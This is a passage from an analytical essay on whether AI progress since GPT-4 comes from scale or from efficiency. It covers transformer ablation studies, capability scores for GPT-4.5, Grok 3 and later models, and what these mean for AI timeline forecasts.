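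Beren Millidge argued the same in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He described 2022 to 2024 as a period of scaling up models and data, and thought that architectural changes, such as DeepSeek's form of attention, had only recently begun to matter more.

Gundlach and colleagues give a different explanation. They started with a small model and removed, one at a time, improvements made to transformers since 2017, such as new activation functions and ways of normalising numbers between layers. Most of these had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, since the transformer and the later improvements together made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Multiplying V3's savings from sparsity, data and attention would probably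 overstate its efficiency in the same way.

The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, by contrast, grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a loss that small runs could reach to 29-fold at a lower loss that required more compute. Extrapolating to typical 2023 budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers and another 3.7-fold from the switch to Chinchilla's balance between model size and amount of training text. On a logarithmic scale, the two switches make up 88% of the efficiency gain that the team could account for.

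If this is right, OpenAI already had most of the gains in the historical trend when it trained GPT-4. GPT-4 was a transformer, and according to the leak its ratio of tokens to active parameters was already close to Chinchilla's. A rate measured from 2012 can then overstate the improvement over GPT-4, just as a dense baseline overstates the gain from sparsity. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of increasingly large MoE models, whose efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of two when measured against dense transformers.

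However, they took the factor of two from other papers, and Tian and colleagues' experiments suggest that this factor grows with the compute budget. The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude in compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme formula to show how scale-dependent gains can mislead. The usual model multiplies algorithm quality *A* by training compute *T*. Suppose instead that

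capability = min(A, T) × T

While *A* is larger than *T*, the algorithms are better than the available compute can exploit, and capability equals *T*². Tripling the compute then raises capability ninefold, so a researcher who divides capability by compute would report a threefold improvement in unchanged algorithms. The paper adds that the dependence on scale may have a simpler cause, since researchers who expect ever-larger runs have reason to look for methods that work best at scale.

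The years after GPT-4 don't fit the extreme formula, because capabilities kept rising while compute barely grew for most leading models. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The speed-up just missed the threshold they had set for calling it real, and their method detected false speed-ups in 38% of simulated histories. Capability was still rising even if it didn't speed up. Epoch AI thinks better data explains recent progress at nearly constant compute more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

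### GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 as tests of scale

The ideal test of whether larger runs still improve models would be to train two models with the same recipe and different amounts of compute. The eight Llama 3 models behind the tmychow curve come close to this, because Meta released them within eight months and probably improved its recipe little in that time. After finding GPT-4.5 on trend, Chow and Gross-Whitaker also started from GPT-4 and assumed that efficiency had improved fourfold a year, which makes GPT-4.5's effective compute about 160 times GPT-4's. They report a very similar result.

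The scores from Ho, Denain and colleagues offer a second check:

| Model | Capability score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1, high setting | 2.28 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 |
| o3, high setting | 2.51 |
| GPT-5, high setting | 2.65 |

GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 above GPT-4. Based on the Llama slopes, a tenfold increase in compute would raise the score by 0.28 to 0.46, so GPT-4.5 improved at least as much as expected from extra compute alone.

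This standard is arguably too low, because OpenAI had almost two years to improve its recipe. At the estimated frontier rate of 0.297 a year, those improvements alone should have added nearly 0.6. Including the average return to compute, GPT-4.5 should have gained about 0.97, twice what it did. It's unclear from the scores whether the larger run added less than the slopes predict or OpenAI's recipe improved more slowly than the frontier. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the comparison itself, because the frontier rate includes reasoning models and GPT-4.5 isn't one.

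The Llama 3 yardstick is also weak, because Llama 3.1 has the lowest return to compute of the three Llama generations, so a model can stay on its trend with a fairly small improvement. A reader of the tmychow essay pointed out that post-training has become more effective and may be more closely targeted at benchmarks, so only a comparison of the pretrained models, which OpenAI hasn't released, could isolate the effect of scale.

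GPT-4.5's reception is easier to understand when it is compared with other models of its time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 0.12 lower, which corresponds to about a twofold difference in effective compute, though GPT-4.5 probably used five or six times as many FLOP. Customers saw a small improvement at a much higher price. *Transformer* reports that the disappointment reinforced growing doubts inside AI companies about scaling.

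Grok 2 and Grok 3 can be compared within a single company. Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, considered this comparison the right way to isolate the effect of scale, and found "massive differences in performance" after a 10- to 15-fold increase in compute. The models were only six months apart, so general progress in training methods had little time to contribute.

Erdil also set out the pessimistic reading. Grok 3 was only somewhat better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much smaller gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though both steps were roughly tenfold in compute. He attributes this to xAI's recipe being worse than its competitors', since Grok 2 had taken about as much compute as GPT-4 and still wasn't a frontier model in 2024. But xAI was improving its recipe while it scaled up, and Erdil concedes that comparing Grok 2 with Grok 3 therefore slightly overstates the effect of scale.

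xAI's Grok 2 was behind the frontier, so much of Grok 3's improvement matched what other companies had already achieved with less compute. A large jump up to the frontier is compatible with weaker returns beyond it. Grok 3 is therefore good evidence that scale still helps a company with a mediocre training recipe, but weaker evidence that it helps a company with the best one.

Later models show more clearly that efficiency could substitute for scale. GPT-5 scores 0.56 above GPT-4.5 and probably took less training compute. At the average Llama slope, a run would need about 28 times more compute to match that gain through compute alone. Grok 4 and o3 have the same score, although Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP and, according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o.

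### What this means for forecasts

Scaling laws have been a main argument for short timelines, which are forecasts that AI will soon match people at most intellectual work. Larger pretraining runs had kept producing better models, so even larger ones would presumably reach that level before long. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that people who expected advanced AI soon because pretraining returns were steady, and who now think those returns have stalled, should push their forecasts back substantially. It does not recommend returning all the way to pre-scaling beliefs, because reasoning and better algorithms have helped more than expected.

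The rapid progress of 2023 to 2025 is evidence of gains in efficiency rather than steady returns to scale, because most leading models were scaled up little. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year, and that better recipes alone would add about 0.3 a year with compute held fixed. A forecaster who extends the full 0.55 is therefore assuming that training compute will keep growing and recipes will keep improving.

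The opposite argument, that returns ran out, depends on GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Both improved on their developer's previous model of the same kind, and GPT-4.5 improved by about as much as the Llama slopes predict. They may still have been poor investments, since post-training offered cheaper gains. A company can stop scaling up pretraining for that reason even if pretraining works as well as before. SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI has since "fixed their pretraining problems", which suggests that some of the disappointment was specific to OpenAI.

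One commenter on *How to Update* argues that GPT-4.5 was too small a step to settle the matter. The commenter thinks some of its competitors were trained on 2023 clusters, which would make GPT-4.5's advantage over them only about threefold, and projects that the systems of 2028 to 2030 will have 120 to 250 times GPT-4.5's compute. Another argues that pretraining needs to scale only until models can automate AI research with the help of reinforcement learning. A third doubts that post-training will scale as reliably as pretraining did.

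Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if the largest efficiency gains depend on scale, a shortage of chips or power would slow improvement in recipes as well as growth in FLOP. They add that researchers may overlook a method that works only at large scale because it shows little benefit, or even does harm, in small experiments. If the gains do depend on scale, forecasts that assume efficiency improves steadily regardless of the size of training runs would be too optimistic for any period in which compute stops growing. Gains from better data may be less vulnerable, though nobody has tested how they change at frontier scale.
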